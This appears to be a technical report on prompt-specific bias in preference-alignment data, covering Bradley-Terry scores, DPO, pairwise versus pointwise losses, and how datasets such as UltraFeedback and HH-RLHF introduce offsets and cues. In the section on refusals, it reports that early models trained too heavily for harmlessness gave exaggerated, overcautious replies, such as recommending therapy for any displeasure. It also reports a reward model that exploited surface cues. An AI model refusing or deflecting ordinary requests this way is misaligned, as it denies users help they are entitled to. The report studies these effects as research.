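# Prompt-specific bias in preference data and the choice of alignment loss

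## Preference pairs, scores and what counts as a prompt-specific bias

Preference alignment is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model using judgments about which responses are better. It follows pretraining, where the model learns to predict text, and usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where it learns to imitate example answers. Most of the judgments are comparisons. A rater (a person or another language model) reads two responses to one prompt and picks the better one, which is often easier than writing a good answer. Training then adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a quantity computed from many thousands of these choices.

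Researchers use "prompt-specific biases" for regularities in the choices that vary with the prompt. The term covers both a score level shared by the two responses to a prompt and a feature that distinguishes the better response from the worse one on only some prompts. A claim that one loss handles prompt-specific bias better than another may therefore hold for the shared score level but not for the distinguishing feature.

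### From a comparison to a score

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write one record of a preference dataset as a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l (w for winning, l for losing). Suppose x is the question "How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk?" The first response reads "About ten minutes, then put it in cold water so that it stops cooking." The second reads "Ten minutes." A rater picks the first. The resulting preference pair doesn't record how much better the first response was, or whether both were good.

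Learning from such a record requires some rule that links choices to numbers. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It gives each response a score r(x, y) and makes the probability of a choice depend on the scores as follows:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

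Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, developers first train a reward model, a separate network that outputs r, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. Without a penalty, the model could drift into odd text that happens to score well, so developers penalise distance from a reference model, which is a frozen copy, normally of the model after SFT. Training maximises the average of r(x, y) minus β times the average of log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)], where π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and both averages run over responses that π produces. A larger β keeps the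 model closer to the reference.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method (DPO) starts from the fact that the penalised objective has a known best solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The term Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it in practice. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the score in terms of the model:

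r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry probability uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the awkward term cancels. (Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes out each line of the algebra.) What remains is the implicit reward, β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)], and the DPO loss for one pair is

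−log σ( β log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Suppose, with invented numbers for the egg question, that β is 0.1. Under the reference model, the long, chosen answer has a log-probability of −42 and the short, rejected one −6, since every extra word lowers a response's probability. After some training, the values are −40 and −9. The implicit rewards are then 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for the chosen response and 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3 for the rejected one. The gap of 0.5 corresponds to a 62% probability of the recorded choice, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 at the start of training to 0.47. The trained model would still produce "Ten minutes." far more often than the longer answer. The implicit reward measures how much each response's log-probability has changed from the reference model, so it can rank the less probable response higher.

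### The part of the score that both responses share

Any score splits into two parts:

r(x, y) = b(x) + a(x, y)

The prompt offset b(x) is the average score of the responses that the dataset holds for prompt x. The remainder a(x, y) distinguishes those responses from each other. In the egg example, b is −0.05, and a is +0.25 for the chosen response and −0.25 for the rejected one. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) use "prompt-specific bias" to mean exactly this offset.

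Bradley-Terry probabilities do not depend on the offset. Take any function c of the prompt and add it to every score:

σ( [r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] ) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Rafailov and colleagues call two scores that differ in this way equivalent. Equivalent scores imply the same preference probabilities and lead to the same best model under the penalised objective, because a bonus added to every response to a prompt does not favour any of them over the others. Comparisons within prompts therefore carry no information about b, no matter how many there are. If a reward model trained only on such comparisons scores one prompt's responses higher than another's, removing that gap would not change the Bradley-Terry loss.

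DPO's implicit reward has a constraint that a free-standing reward model does not, because the probabilities of all responses to a prompt must add up to one. The model therefore cannot raise the probability of every response, but it can raise both recorded responses by lowering unrecorded ones. With β at 0.1, an offset of 0.2 means that the geometric average of the two recorded responses' probabilities is about seven times what it is under the reference model. The offset of an implicit reward thus measures how much probability the recorded pair has gained or lost together.

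An easy prompt with two good answers is the simplest case of an offset. Raters scoring answers from 0 to 4 might give 3.9 and 3.7 to two answers to a simple factual question, and 1.2 and 1.0 to two answers to a hard proof. The gap is 0.2 both times, but the averages are 3.8 and 1.1. Gorbatovski and colleagues built an artificial dataset with this kind of offset. Each prompt is a random number between 0 and 1, and each of its two responses has a random quality. They subtracted the pair's average from both qualities to remove any natural offset, then added 0.9 to both if the prompt's number was below 0.5. Adding the same amount to both doesn't change any labels, because the better response in each pair stays better.

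### A feature that separates them on some prompts

A prompt-dependent cue belongs to a(x, y). Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, of which 100 concern medicine. The longer answer wins 80 of the medical pairs and 450 of the other 900. A Bradley-Terry score can fit this by giving the longer answer a lead of log(80/20), or about 1.39, on medical prompts and no lead elsewhere. Subtracting one response's score from the other's does not remove that lead, because only the longer response has it. DPO will therefore train the model to favor longer answers on medical prompts, just as it would train in any other preference in the data.

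Over the whole dataset the longer answer wins 53% of the time, so a check of average lengths would find almost nothing. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) reports something similar in real data. Chosen and rejected responses in its dataset were about equally long overall, but longer responses clearly had the advantage in some categories of question, such as one about AI professors. The paper suggests this may be because the data reflect an assumption that professors like detail. Shorter responses can also have the advantage. In *ProDS* (2025), the responses that GPT-4 judged better on the WizardLM test set, a collection of instructions for language models, were 7% shorter than the others.

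Such cues are a natural worry in medicine, because a confident, thorough-looking answer may be wrong in ways that a reader misses. For *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected 26,804 blind comparisons of medical answers from more than 700 clinicians, who also rated the answers for accuracy and harmlessness. When the researchers tried to predict the clinicians' choices from different groups of features, surface features (length, plus ratings of clarity and completeness where available) explained slightly more of the variation than the accuracy and harmlessness ratings did. This is concerning, although clarity and completeness also matter in a medical answer. Because all the prompts were clinical, the result cannot show that length counts for more in medicine than elsewhere, and the 80-to-20 split above remains an illustration.

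### Dependence on the prompt does not prove an artefact

An artefact is a regularity that comes from the data collection method rather than from what the raters had to judge. Offsets and cues are not necessarily artefacts. For example, if a user asks for a one-sentence answer, raters should prefer the shorter response, and a model that learns to be brief on such prompts has learned what the user wanted.

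There is some evidence that the weight people give to length reflects taste. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared participants' ratings of AI responses with the requests they typed. Participants who more often asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight when rating. For each standard deviation increase in such requests, the weight was lower by 0.78 rating points per standard deviation of length. The evidence is correlational, and it concerns differences between people more than differences between prompts. Requests for shorter answers within the same conversation had no detectable association with the weight on length, but participants wrote those requests after giving their ratings, so the null result is weak evidence about raters who know in advance that brevity matters.

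Offsets can also reflect real differences in quality. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested this by using six reward models to select the best 30% of responses from a pool that covered many prompts, so responses to different prompts competed. The responses came from HelpSteer, a dataset with human helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. Before selecting, the researchers subtracted from each score the reward model's average score for other responses to the same prompt. This left the rankings within each prompt unchanged but lowered the average helpfulness of the selected responses for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The subtracted averages had therefore carried information about quality.

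The same researchers also ran the test on IFEval, where a program checks whether a response obeyed its instructions, and compliance fell for all six models there too. The human ratings might share the offset, for instance because raters were lenient on certain prompts, but leniency cannot explain the IFEval result. However, about a quarter of the variation in HelpSteer's ratings lay between prompts, compared with almost none in its successor HelpSteer2, so how closely an offset is related to quality will differ between datasets.

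Four cases follow, and a dataset may contain all of them at once:

| | Offset shared by both responses | Cue that separates the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Real quality or preference | Both answers to an easy question are good | The shorter answer wins where the user asked for brevity |
| Artefact of collection | One batch of prompts went to lenient raters, who gave every answer a high mark | The longer medical answer wins because raters could not check the content |

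Comparisons alone do not show which row a cue belongs in. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies raters who consider only some of the differences between two responses and otherwise rely on a default, such as a preference for familiar formats or concise answers. Bradley-Terry scores can represent such a default perfectly, so the fitted score includes it. When the default outweighs the difference the rater considered, the fitted score ranks the pair in the wrong order. The paper also argues that, without extra assumptions, no amount of comparison data can distinguish between reward, attention and defaults.

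A good Bradley-Terry fit therefore does not show that the preferences are unbiased. An exact Bradley-Terry score exists whenever the log-odds of the choices add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons (A against B, B against C, C against A). A dataset with two responses per prompt has no such cycles within a prompt, so the condition holds automatically. A reward model that picks up a surface cue has not necessarily made a statistical mistake either. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to exploit surface cues that did predict the chosen response in its training data, a public preference dataset.

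### Pairwise losses, pointwise losses and the data they need

Write r_w for the score of the chosen response and r_l for that of the rejected one. Gorbatovski and colleagues sort the losses by how the two scores enter. A pairwise loss depends only on their difference:

loss = φ(r_w − r_l)

A pointwise loss has a separate term for each score:

loss = ψ₊(r_w) + ψ₋(r_l)

DPO is pairwise, with φ(u) = −log σ(u). Other pairwise losses are IPO (Identity Preference Optimization), which pulls the gap towards a fixed target; SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization), which uses no reference model; and the alignment term of ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization), which computes its score from the odds of a response.

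The simplest pointwise loss, −log σ(r_w) − log σ(−r_l), separately rewards a high score for the chosen response and a low score for the rejected one. ASFT (Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning) applies this formula to odds. NCA (Noise Contrastive Alignment), APO-Zero (a version of Anchored Preference Optimization) and BCO (Binary Classifier Optimization) are also pointwise. Cal-DPO (Calibrated Direct Preference Optimization) combines a pairwise term with two terms that pull each score towards its own target. This report groups it with the pointwise losses because its value depends on the absolute level of the scores.

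The egg pair has scores of 0.2 and −0.3. Adding 2 to both leaves the DPO loss at 0.47 but raises the plain pointwise loss from 1.15 to 1.97. Training with a pointwise loss therefore tends to adjust this offset, which has no effect on a pairwise loss.

The form of the loss is separate from the form of the data. Paired data hold two responses to each prompt and a choice between them. Unpaired data hold single responses marked good or bad, as with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons of a chat product, and a prompt may have only one response. Liu and colleagues call these two kinds of feedback pair-wise and point-wise, which can be confused with the names for the losses. A pairwise loss needs paired data, but a pointwise loss can use either kind, because one can split a pair into a good response and a bad one.

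However, splitting can penalize good answers. "Rejected" means only "worse than the other response", and the rejected answer to the easy question above earned 3.7 out of 4. The plain pointwise loss still pushes that answer's score below zero, as it would for a useless answer.

### Which loss for this dataset?

Developers face this choice in practice. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes training a family of language models on roughly 700,000 conversations with a group of length-normalised direct alignment losses. A team with other data might reasonably have chosen differently. Lambert considers the choice of algorithm far less important than the starting model and the data. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that whether a loss is pairwise or pointwise mattered more than which score it used, at least for some models and tasks. They hypothesise that pointwise losses use a model's limited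 capacity to remove offsets, but they leave open whether removing an offset is desirable.

*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) criticises earlier work for treating the quality of preference data as a property of the data itself, because the model and the training objective also affect how useful a pair is.

The practical questions are which loss to use for a given dataset and model, and how to tell whether that choice was right. A higher benchmark score is weak evidence, because one loss may beat another either by devoting no training to a harmless offset or by training the model to favor long answers, which the benchmark's judge happens to favor too.

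## How collecting prompts, responses and labels creates the biases

A preference pair records which response won, but not why. How developers built the dataset often helps explain the result. They choose prompts, sample several responses to each, have people or models rate the responses, and turn the ratings into pairs. An offset can enter at any step that treats some prompts differently from others. A cue can enter only if the two responses to a prompt differ in some feature, which Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, call a measurable preference. If every pair in a dataset consists of two formal answers, the ratings can't show whether people like formality.

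Two well-known datasets show how this happens. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated responses from many different models. In Anthropic's helpful and harmless data (HH-RLHF), people chose between two responses while chatting with a model.

### Choosing the prompts

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) uses 63,967 prompts from six public collections. About 20,000 came from ShareGPT, which contains chatbot conversations, and about 10,000 each from UltraChat and Evol-Instruct, which contain general requests to an assistant. The remaining 37% or so came from FLAN, a large set of language-processing tasks, TruthfulQA, whose questions invite false answers, and FalseQA, whose questions rest on false premises.

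Mixing sources in this way probably creates offsets between prompts. A classification task from FLAN may have one short correct answer that several models all find, while a business plan can go wrong in many ways. If average ratings differ for this reason, the offset reflects real differences in how well the models did.

System prompts, the instructions a model receives before the user's message, are a less obvious influence. To vary the responses, Cui and colleagues added a principle to each system prompt. They wrote one principle for each of four qualities (instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness) and had GPT-4 write ten more. Each source of prompts had its own selection of principles, and the researchers drew one at random for every response. Two answers to the same question may therefore differ because the models had different instructions, and the possible differences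 depend on the question's source. This could produce a prompt-dependent cue that nobody can trace without the system prompts.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers (paid online contractors) wrote the prompts. For the helpfulness data, they asked a model for help with any task involving text. For the harmlessness data, they red-teamed the model, trying to provoke harmful responses such as help planning a bank robbery. After each message, the worker saw two responses, picked one, and continued the conversation from there. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons.

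The workers picked the better response in helpfulness conversations and the more harmful one in red-teaming conversations. Each pick became part of the next prompt, so helpfulness conversations tended to improve as they went on and red-teaming conversations tended to get worse. By the fourth turn of a red-teaming conversation, the model may be continuing from three bad replies of its own. Both candidate responses for that turn are then likely to be worse than usual, and this shared drop in quality is an offset.

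The same person also wrote the prompt and judged the answers, so if a worker who dislikes lists mostly asks about cooking, the data will show a dislike of lists on cooking prompts. When the researchers first assessed their workers, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data, so individual tastes could have had a large effect. In Community Alignment, a dataset that identifies its annotators, Movva and colleagues found a strong average preference for bulleted lists over paragraphs, but estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs.

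### Sampling the responses

Cui and colleagues used a pool of 17 models, ranging from GPT-4 to much weaker systems such as Pythia-12B. They drew four at random for each prompt, so GPT-4 answered about 24% of the prompts. One prompt might be assigned GPT-4, ChatGPT, Bard and the largest LLaMA2 model, while an equally difficult one is assigned Alpaca, Falcon, MPT and Pythia. The first prompt will have a higher average rating simply because of the draw, and developers can detect this offset only if they record which model wrote each response.

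Differences in model strength can also create cues, because if the strongest models happen to share a style, that style will predict which response wins. Cui and colleagues tried to prevent this by including several sizes of some models, such as LLaMA2-Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so that the same style would appear in both better and worse answers. But MPT, Falcon, StarChat and Pythia each contributed only one model. Varying the size also wouldn't help if a family of models were good at code and poor at fiction, since its style would then tend to win on coding prompts and lose on creative ones.

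Two other datasets show how much the sampling method matters. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses were sampled independently from 21 models, while Community Alignment's came from one model prompted to give four responses with diverse values. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's pairs differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with a topic such as abortion at all, while Community Alignment's differed more in content, such as whether a response discussed environmental issues. PRISM can therefore teach a model a good deal about when to refuse, and Community Alignment probably much less.

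In the helpful and harmless data, the responding models changed during the project:

| Batch | Source of most responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | An early model, similar to a plain language model with example dialogues in its prompt | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same kind of model, with a reward model picking the best of (usually) 16 responses | 52,000 | 2,000 |
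| Online | Models after RLHF, updated roughly weekly | 22,000 | 0 |

Helpfulness comparisons make up 73% of the total. More importantly, about 95% of the red-teaming comparisons come from the base batch, compared with 37% of the helpfulness comparisons. Any score that tracks quality would probably be lower on red-teaming prompts, partly because weaker models answered them. Harmful requests may be harder to answer well, but a developer can't establish that from this dataset, even if the scores alone seem to suggest it.

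The batches also differ in how predictable the labels are. Bai and colleagues' final reward model predicted the workers' choices in 74% of held-out base comparisons, 70% of rejection-sampling comparisons and 67% of online ones. They take this as a sign that better responses are harder to tell apart.

### Rating the responses

GPT-4 gave each UltraFeedback response a mark from 1 to 5 for each of the four qualities. To make the marks more consistent, Cui and colleagues supplied written standards, required a reason for each mark, and showed GPT-4 all four responses to a prompt at once. But when responses are marked together, each one's mark can depend on the other three. A mediocre answer might get a higher mark next to three poor ones, which would shrink the offset that the draw of models creates.

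They also collected overall marks for single responses. A reward model trained on the four separate marks, along with other public data, predicted human choices on the WebGPT dataset 65.2% of the time, compared with 62.0% for one trained on the overall marks. On three other datasets, their accuracy differed by at most about one percentage point. The comparison changed both whether qualities were marked separately and whether responses were marked together, so either change could explain the advantage on WebGPT.

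In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got better results when the rater scored one response at a time instead of two. They had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rate responses from 0 to 9, then used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on the resulting pairs. The trained model averaged 43.5 out of 100 across several benchmarks when the rater saw single responses, and 41.5 when it saw two at once. The average fell to 40.3 with the most elaborate procedure, which also required the rater to explain its scores and follow a detailed checklist written by a language model for the type of task. The researchers suspect that artefacts in the checklists narrowed the rater's judgment. Using a separate checklist for each type of task can also easily introduce prompt-dependent cues, although they did not test for these.

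Some raters are less reliable on some kinds of prompt. Cui and colleagues asked three students to judge 400 pairs, allowing ties. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, about as often as the students agreed with each other. But on coding, maths and logic, GPT-4 called fewer ties than the students and more often judged the researchers' own model the loser. An expert who worked out the correct answers got results close to the students'. The sample was small, but the results suggest that GPT-4's labels are least trustworthy on the prompts where correctness matters most.

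### Two instructions, and what they do to refusals

In the helpfulness task, Bai and colleagues told workers to choose the more helpful and honest response. In red teaming, workers chose the more harmful response, so training treats the other one as preferred. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

These instructions make refusals good on some prompts and bad on others. "I can't answer that" is a poor reply to a question about tax forms, but Bai and colleagues think it is probably enough for a very good score on a red-teaming prompt. They found that reward models trained mainly to judge one of the two qualities did much worse than chance on the other. A model can score that badly only if it has learned a preference opposite to the one in the other data, so this is an unusually clear case of a prompt-dependent cue.

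Movva and colleagues analysed the dataset and found both sides of the pattern. With length held constant, responses that engaged with violent or illegal requests won 14 percentage points less often than refusals. Responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question instead of answering directly also won 14 points less often.

Most of this bias reflects real preference, since a good assistant should refuse some requests and answer others. But some of it is an artefact of how the data were collected. Red-teaming workers continued each conversation from the worse response, so the data contain few examples of excellent responses to harmful requests, especially after the first turn. An excellent response might explain why the request is harmful or try to talk the person out of it. A curt refusal is easier to learn and also wins comparisons against harmful help.

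Many of the models that Bai and colleagues trained early on gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained the models too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and they partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. They also recommended that others ask workers to choose the best response, although workers in early trials sometimes found it confusing to provoke harm and then pick the least harmful response.

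Developers can also use only one half of the data. *Constitutional AI* (2022) trained its initial models on the helpfulness comparisons alone, to get a purely helpful assistant as a starting point.

The workers' choices were also noisy, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with them only about 63% of the time on a sample of comparisons. Bai and colleagues did not expect workers to check facts much, and report that they often preferred responses with broken web links. Responses to requests for sources are more likely to contain links than responses to requests for poems, so this artefact also depends on the prompt.

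### Turning ratings into pairs

To train a reward model on UltraFeedback alone, Cui and colleagues averaged the four marks for each response and labelled the response with the higher average as chosen. A less truthful response can therefore be chosen if its other marks are high enough. For example, a response with 5 for instruction-following, 2 for truthfulness, 4 for honesty and 5 for helpfulness averages 4.0, and is chosen over a response with 3, 5, 4 and 3 in the same order, which averages 3.75.

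Four responses make six possible pairs per prompt, or about 384,000 in total. Cui and colleagues count 340,025, presumably because ties produce no pair. Many developers want only one pair per prompt, so they need a rule for choosing it. Two options are best-versus-worst, which pairs the highest-rated response with the lowest-rated, and best-versus-random, which pairs the highest-rated response with a random choice from the rest. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that Khaki and colleagues found the two rules performed similarly.

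Even so, the pairing rules can differ in how often they pair answers that differ on a cue such as length. Suppose a prompt has two long and two short answers of equal quality, and the rater gives the long ones an extra half mark. Best-versus-worst always pairs a long winner with a short loser. Best-versus-random does so two-thirds of the time, and otherwise pairs the two long answers. It is therefore hard to interpret a claim that one loss beat another "on UltraFeedback" without knowing how the researchers formed the pairs.

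Binarisation reduces two ratings to "chosen" and "rejected". On a scale from 0 to 9, pairs rated 9 and 8, 3 and 2, and 9 and 2 all receive the same label. This discards both the offset, meaning how highly the pair is rated overall, and the size of the gap between the two ratings. The helpful and harmless data lost similar information. Workers could indicate how strongly they preferred a response, but Bai and colleagues dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

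For a pairwise loss, binarisation discards only the size of the gap between the ratings in a pair. The plain pointwise loss uses only the two labels, so it will lower the score of the response rated 8 and raise the score of the response rated 3.

The discarded ratings can still help in deciding which pairs to train on. He et al. compared pairs whose chosen response was rated at least 8 with pairs whose chosen response was rated 6 or less, keeping the distribution of rating gaps the same. The model trained on the highly rated pairs scored 9.35 points higher on average. Both models were trained with DPO, a pairwise loss, so the benefit cannot have come from the loss responding to the level of the ratings. The most likely explanation is that DPO trains the model on the text of the chosen response, and text rated 9 is better training material than text rated 3. However, selecting pairs by rating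 also selects prompts. Prompts on which no model scored above 6 are probably harder or stranger than the rest, and this may account for some of the difference.

Pan and colleagues avoided much of this problem by giving every prompt five responses of different quality, as judged by a reward model. When they kept the worst response as the rejected one and improved the chosen response from "low" to "best", the trained model's length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, rose from 25.8 to 36.5 on UltraFeedback prompts. When they kept the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected response, the score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5. They conclude that the quality of rejected responses matters much less than that of chosen ones. That seems right, although on these prompts the score rose slightly each time the rejected response got worse. "Quality" here also includes any surface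 features that raise the reward model's scores.

The size of the gap matters too. He et al. got the best results from gaps of 2 or 3 points. Gaps of 1 point gave results 1.3 points lower on average, and gaps of 4 or more gave results 5.4 points lower. They suggest that small gaps are noisy and that large ones make the comparison too easy.

### When the source of a response predicts its label

A response's author can itself become a cue. Pan and colleagues derive the best solution for DPO without assuming that the Bradley-Terry model holds. Let π_w(y | x) be the probability of response y among the chosen responses to prompt x, and π_l(y | x) its probability among the rejected ones. If the two responses in each pair are independent draws from these distributions, the DPO loss is lowest when

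π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · [π_w(y | x)/π_l(y | x)]^(1/β)

The implicit reward is then log[π_w(y | x)/π_l(y | x)], plus a constant for each prompt. Any feature more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones raises the reward, whether or not the rater cared about it.

Suppose that one model in the pool is good at code and often begins its responses with "Certainly!". On coding prompts, 60% of the chosen responses begin this way and 20% of the rejected ones do. In 48% of pairs only the chosen response has the opening (0.6 × 0.8), and in 8% only the rejected one does (0.4 × 0.2). When only one response has the opening, it is therefore the chosen one six times out of seven. If the responses differ in no other way, the best-fitting score gives "Certainly!" a lead of log 6, or about 1.8. With β at 0.1, the odds of using it would rise by a factor of 6¹⁰, which is about 60 million. Real training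 stops long before that point, but it raises the odds too.

He and colleagues tested an extreme version. In one dataset, every chosen response was a highly rated one from the model they were about to train, and every rejected response was a low-rated one from another model. A second dataset reversed the sources. A third always paired one response from the trained model with one from outside, but either could win. The average scores on three benchmarks were as follows:

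| Chosen responses | Rejected responses | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Either source | Either source | 29.4 |
| The trained model | Other models | 23.4 |
| Other models | The trained model | 15.9 |

The model averaged 16.9 on the same benchmarks before training, so training on the reversed dataset left it slightly worse than no preference training, even though the chosen responses had higher ratings than the rejected ones. He and colleagues think the model learned to recognise the source of a response instead of its quality. When all the rejected responses are the model's own, DPO can also reduce the loss by making the model's normal way of writing less likely.

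A result from Pan and colleagues seems to contradict this. They too used good responses from elsewhere as chosen and the model's own as rejected, but their model improved from 12.7 to 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, possibly because they generated new rejected responses during training. Each step of DPO raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. If the rejected responses are fresh samples from the current model, the downward pushes roughly cancel on average, because a model's probabilities must add up to one. That leaves mostly the upward push, which amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. Supervised fine-tuning on the same responses indeed scored almost as well, at 35.8.

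He and colleagues generated their rejected responses once, from the starting model, so the pushes stopped cancelling after the model began to change. Neither paper tests this explanation directly, and the experiments differ in other ways, including how the researchers selected the rejected responses.

Including some of the trained model's own responses in the preference data generally helps. In experiments by He and colleagues, pairs that mixed the trained model's responses with other models' beat pairs drawn entirely from other models by 1.4 points, and pairs drawn entirely from the trained model by 2.6. When Pan and colleagues used pairs with a rejected response from the trained model for 10% of their data, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 if the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 if they were poor.

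### What finished datasets reward

A developer who inherits a dataset may not know how it was made and has to infer this from the response pairs. Movva and colleagues built a method for this and applied it to seven datasets. They convert each response into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and subtract one embedding from the other in each pair. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then describes each difference using about four of 32 possible features. A language model names the features from examples, and a regression estimates how each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

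The features predicted choices with an average score of 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A reward model scored 0.77, so the features capture much of what is predictable. The method finds correlations, so it can't show that a feature caused anyone's choice. The researchers also removed maths and coding prompts, where correctness may decide the label.

Raters consistently liked direct, relevant answers and structured formatting, but most other preferences varied between datasets. Jokes helped on Reddit and on LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, but hurt in the helpful and harmless data. Refusal was the most disliked feature on LMArena, where responses that refused won 31 points less often. Many of the requests there were toxic, and visitors overwhelmingly voted for the model that complied.

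These results describe whole datasets more than types of prompt. But developers often merge datasets with different prompts. The merged dataset may then reward jokes in answers to the kinds of question people ask on Reddit and penalise them elsewhere, even if no individual rater's taste depended on the question.

In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability won 34 points less often. Most annotators were politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. The preference was reasonable for those prompts, but a model could wrongly apply it to questions where the environment matters.

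Researchers can correct the pairs that carry a cue once they know which ones they are. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 LMArena pairs that most strongly showed the dislike of refusals. A reward model trained on the corrected data got 46.2% of the safety questions right on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, up from 8.9%. Guessing would give 25%. Its performance on other questions did not change detectably.

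The table below lists the signs that a developer can look for at each step.

| Construction step | Regularity | Offset or cue | Sign by which it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing prompts | Some sources contain easier tasks | Offset | Average ratings differ between sources even when the same model responds |
| Choosing prompts | Raters write their own prompts | Cue | A preference follows the rater more closely than the topic |
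| Choosing prompts | Earlier picks become part of later prompts | Offset | Average quality rises or falls over a conversation |
| Sampling responses | Some prompts draw stronger models by chance | Offset | Differences between prompts shrink when the same models respond |
| Sampling responses | Newer models answered mostly one type of prompt | Offset | Batch and prompt type largely coincide |
| Sampling responses | A model with a distinctive style is good at only some tasks | Cue | The model's name predicts a win on some types of prompt and a loss on others |
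| Rating | Instructions differ between types of prompt | Cue | Refusals win on one type and lose on another |
| Rating | Raters cannot check some answers | Cue | Raters and experts disagree more on some types of prompt; broken links win |
| Forming pairs | Binarisation hides the level of quality | Offset | Pairs with the same label have very different original ratings |
| Forming pairs | Chosen and rejected responses come from different models | Cue | The source of a response is enough to predict its label |
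| Merging datasets | Raters in different datasets had opposite tastes | Cue | A feature wins in one dataset and loses in another |

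## Measuring prompt-specific bias before training

Many of these signs depend on records that a finished dataset may lack, such as which model wrote each response. But a developer can run four checks with only the prompts, responses and labels, plus the original ratings if they are available. An intraclass correlation and a prompt-only predictor can reveal offsets, while a response-only predictor and a regression by prompt type can reveal cues. These checks don't require training the language model itself, but they can't prove that a regularity is an artefact.

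### How much of the variation lies between prompts

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts and how much lies between responses to the same prompt. When every prompt has two responses, Gorbatovski and colleagues calculate it as

ICC = 2 · Var(prompt mean) / Var(all scores) − 1

The prompt mean is the prompt offset, so the formula compares the variance of the offsets with the variance of the individual scores.

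Suppose one prompt's responses score 2 and 1, and another's score 0 and −1. The prompt means are 1.5 and −0.5, and their variance is 1. The variance of the four scores is 1.25, so the ICC is 2 × 1/1.25 − 1 = 0.6. If we subtract each prompt's mean from its scores, both prompts have the scores 0.5 and −0.5, and the better response still leads by 1 on each. The means are now both 0, so their variance is 0 and the ICC is −1.

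The ICC equals the correlation between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, counting each pair in both orders. At 1, the two responses always have identical scores, so all the variation lies between prompts. At −1, every prompt has the same mean, so all the variation lies within prompts. At 0, the two scores are uncorrelated, but the prompt means still account for half the variance, because the average of two uncorrelated scores has half the variance of a single score. A dataset with no offset would therefore normally have an ICC near 0, and a value near −1 usually means that someone has subtracted the prompt means.

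With k responses per prompt, the formula becomes [k · Var(prompt mean)/Var(all scores) − 1]/(k − 1). Its lowest possible value is −1/(k − 1), or −1/3 for four responses.

The calculation requires ratings or model scores. Coding "chosen" as 1 and "rejected" as 0 gives every pair a mean of 0.5, so the ICC is −1 for any paired dataset, however large the offsets were before binarisation. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' artificial dataset, the added offset raises the ICC of the underlying qualities from −1 to about 0.66, but the ICC of the labels stays at −1.

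In real ratings, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found an ICC of 0.26 for HelpSteer and −0.01 for the validation set of HelpSteer2. The second estimate, from 519 prompts, has a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.10, so a few hundred pairs give only a rough value. HelpSteer2's 10,160 training prompts gave 0.02, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.04. The two datasets differ in their responses, raters and rating procedures, and the researchers can't tell which difference explains the gap.

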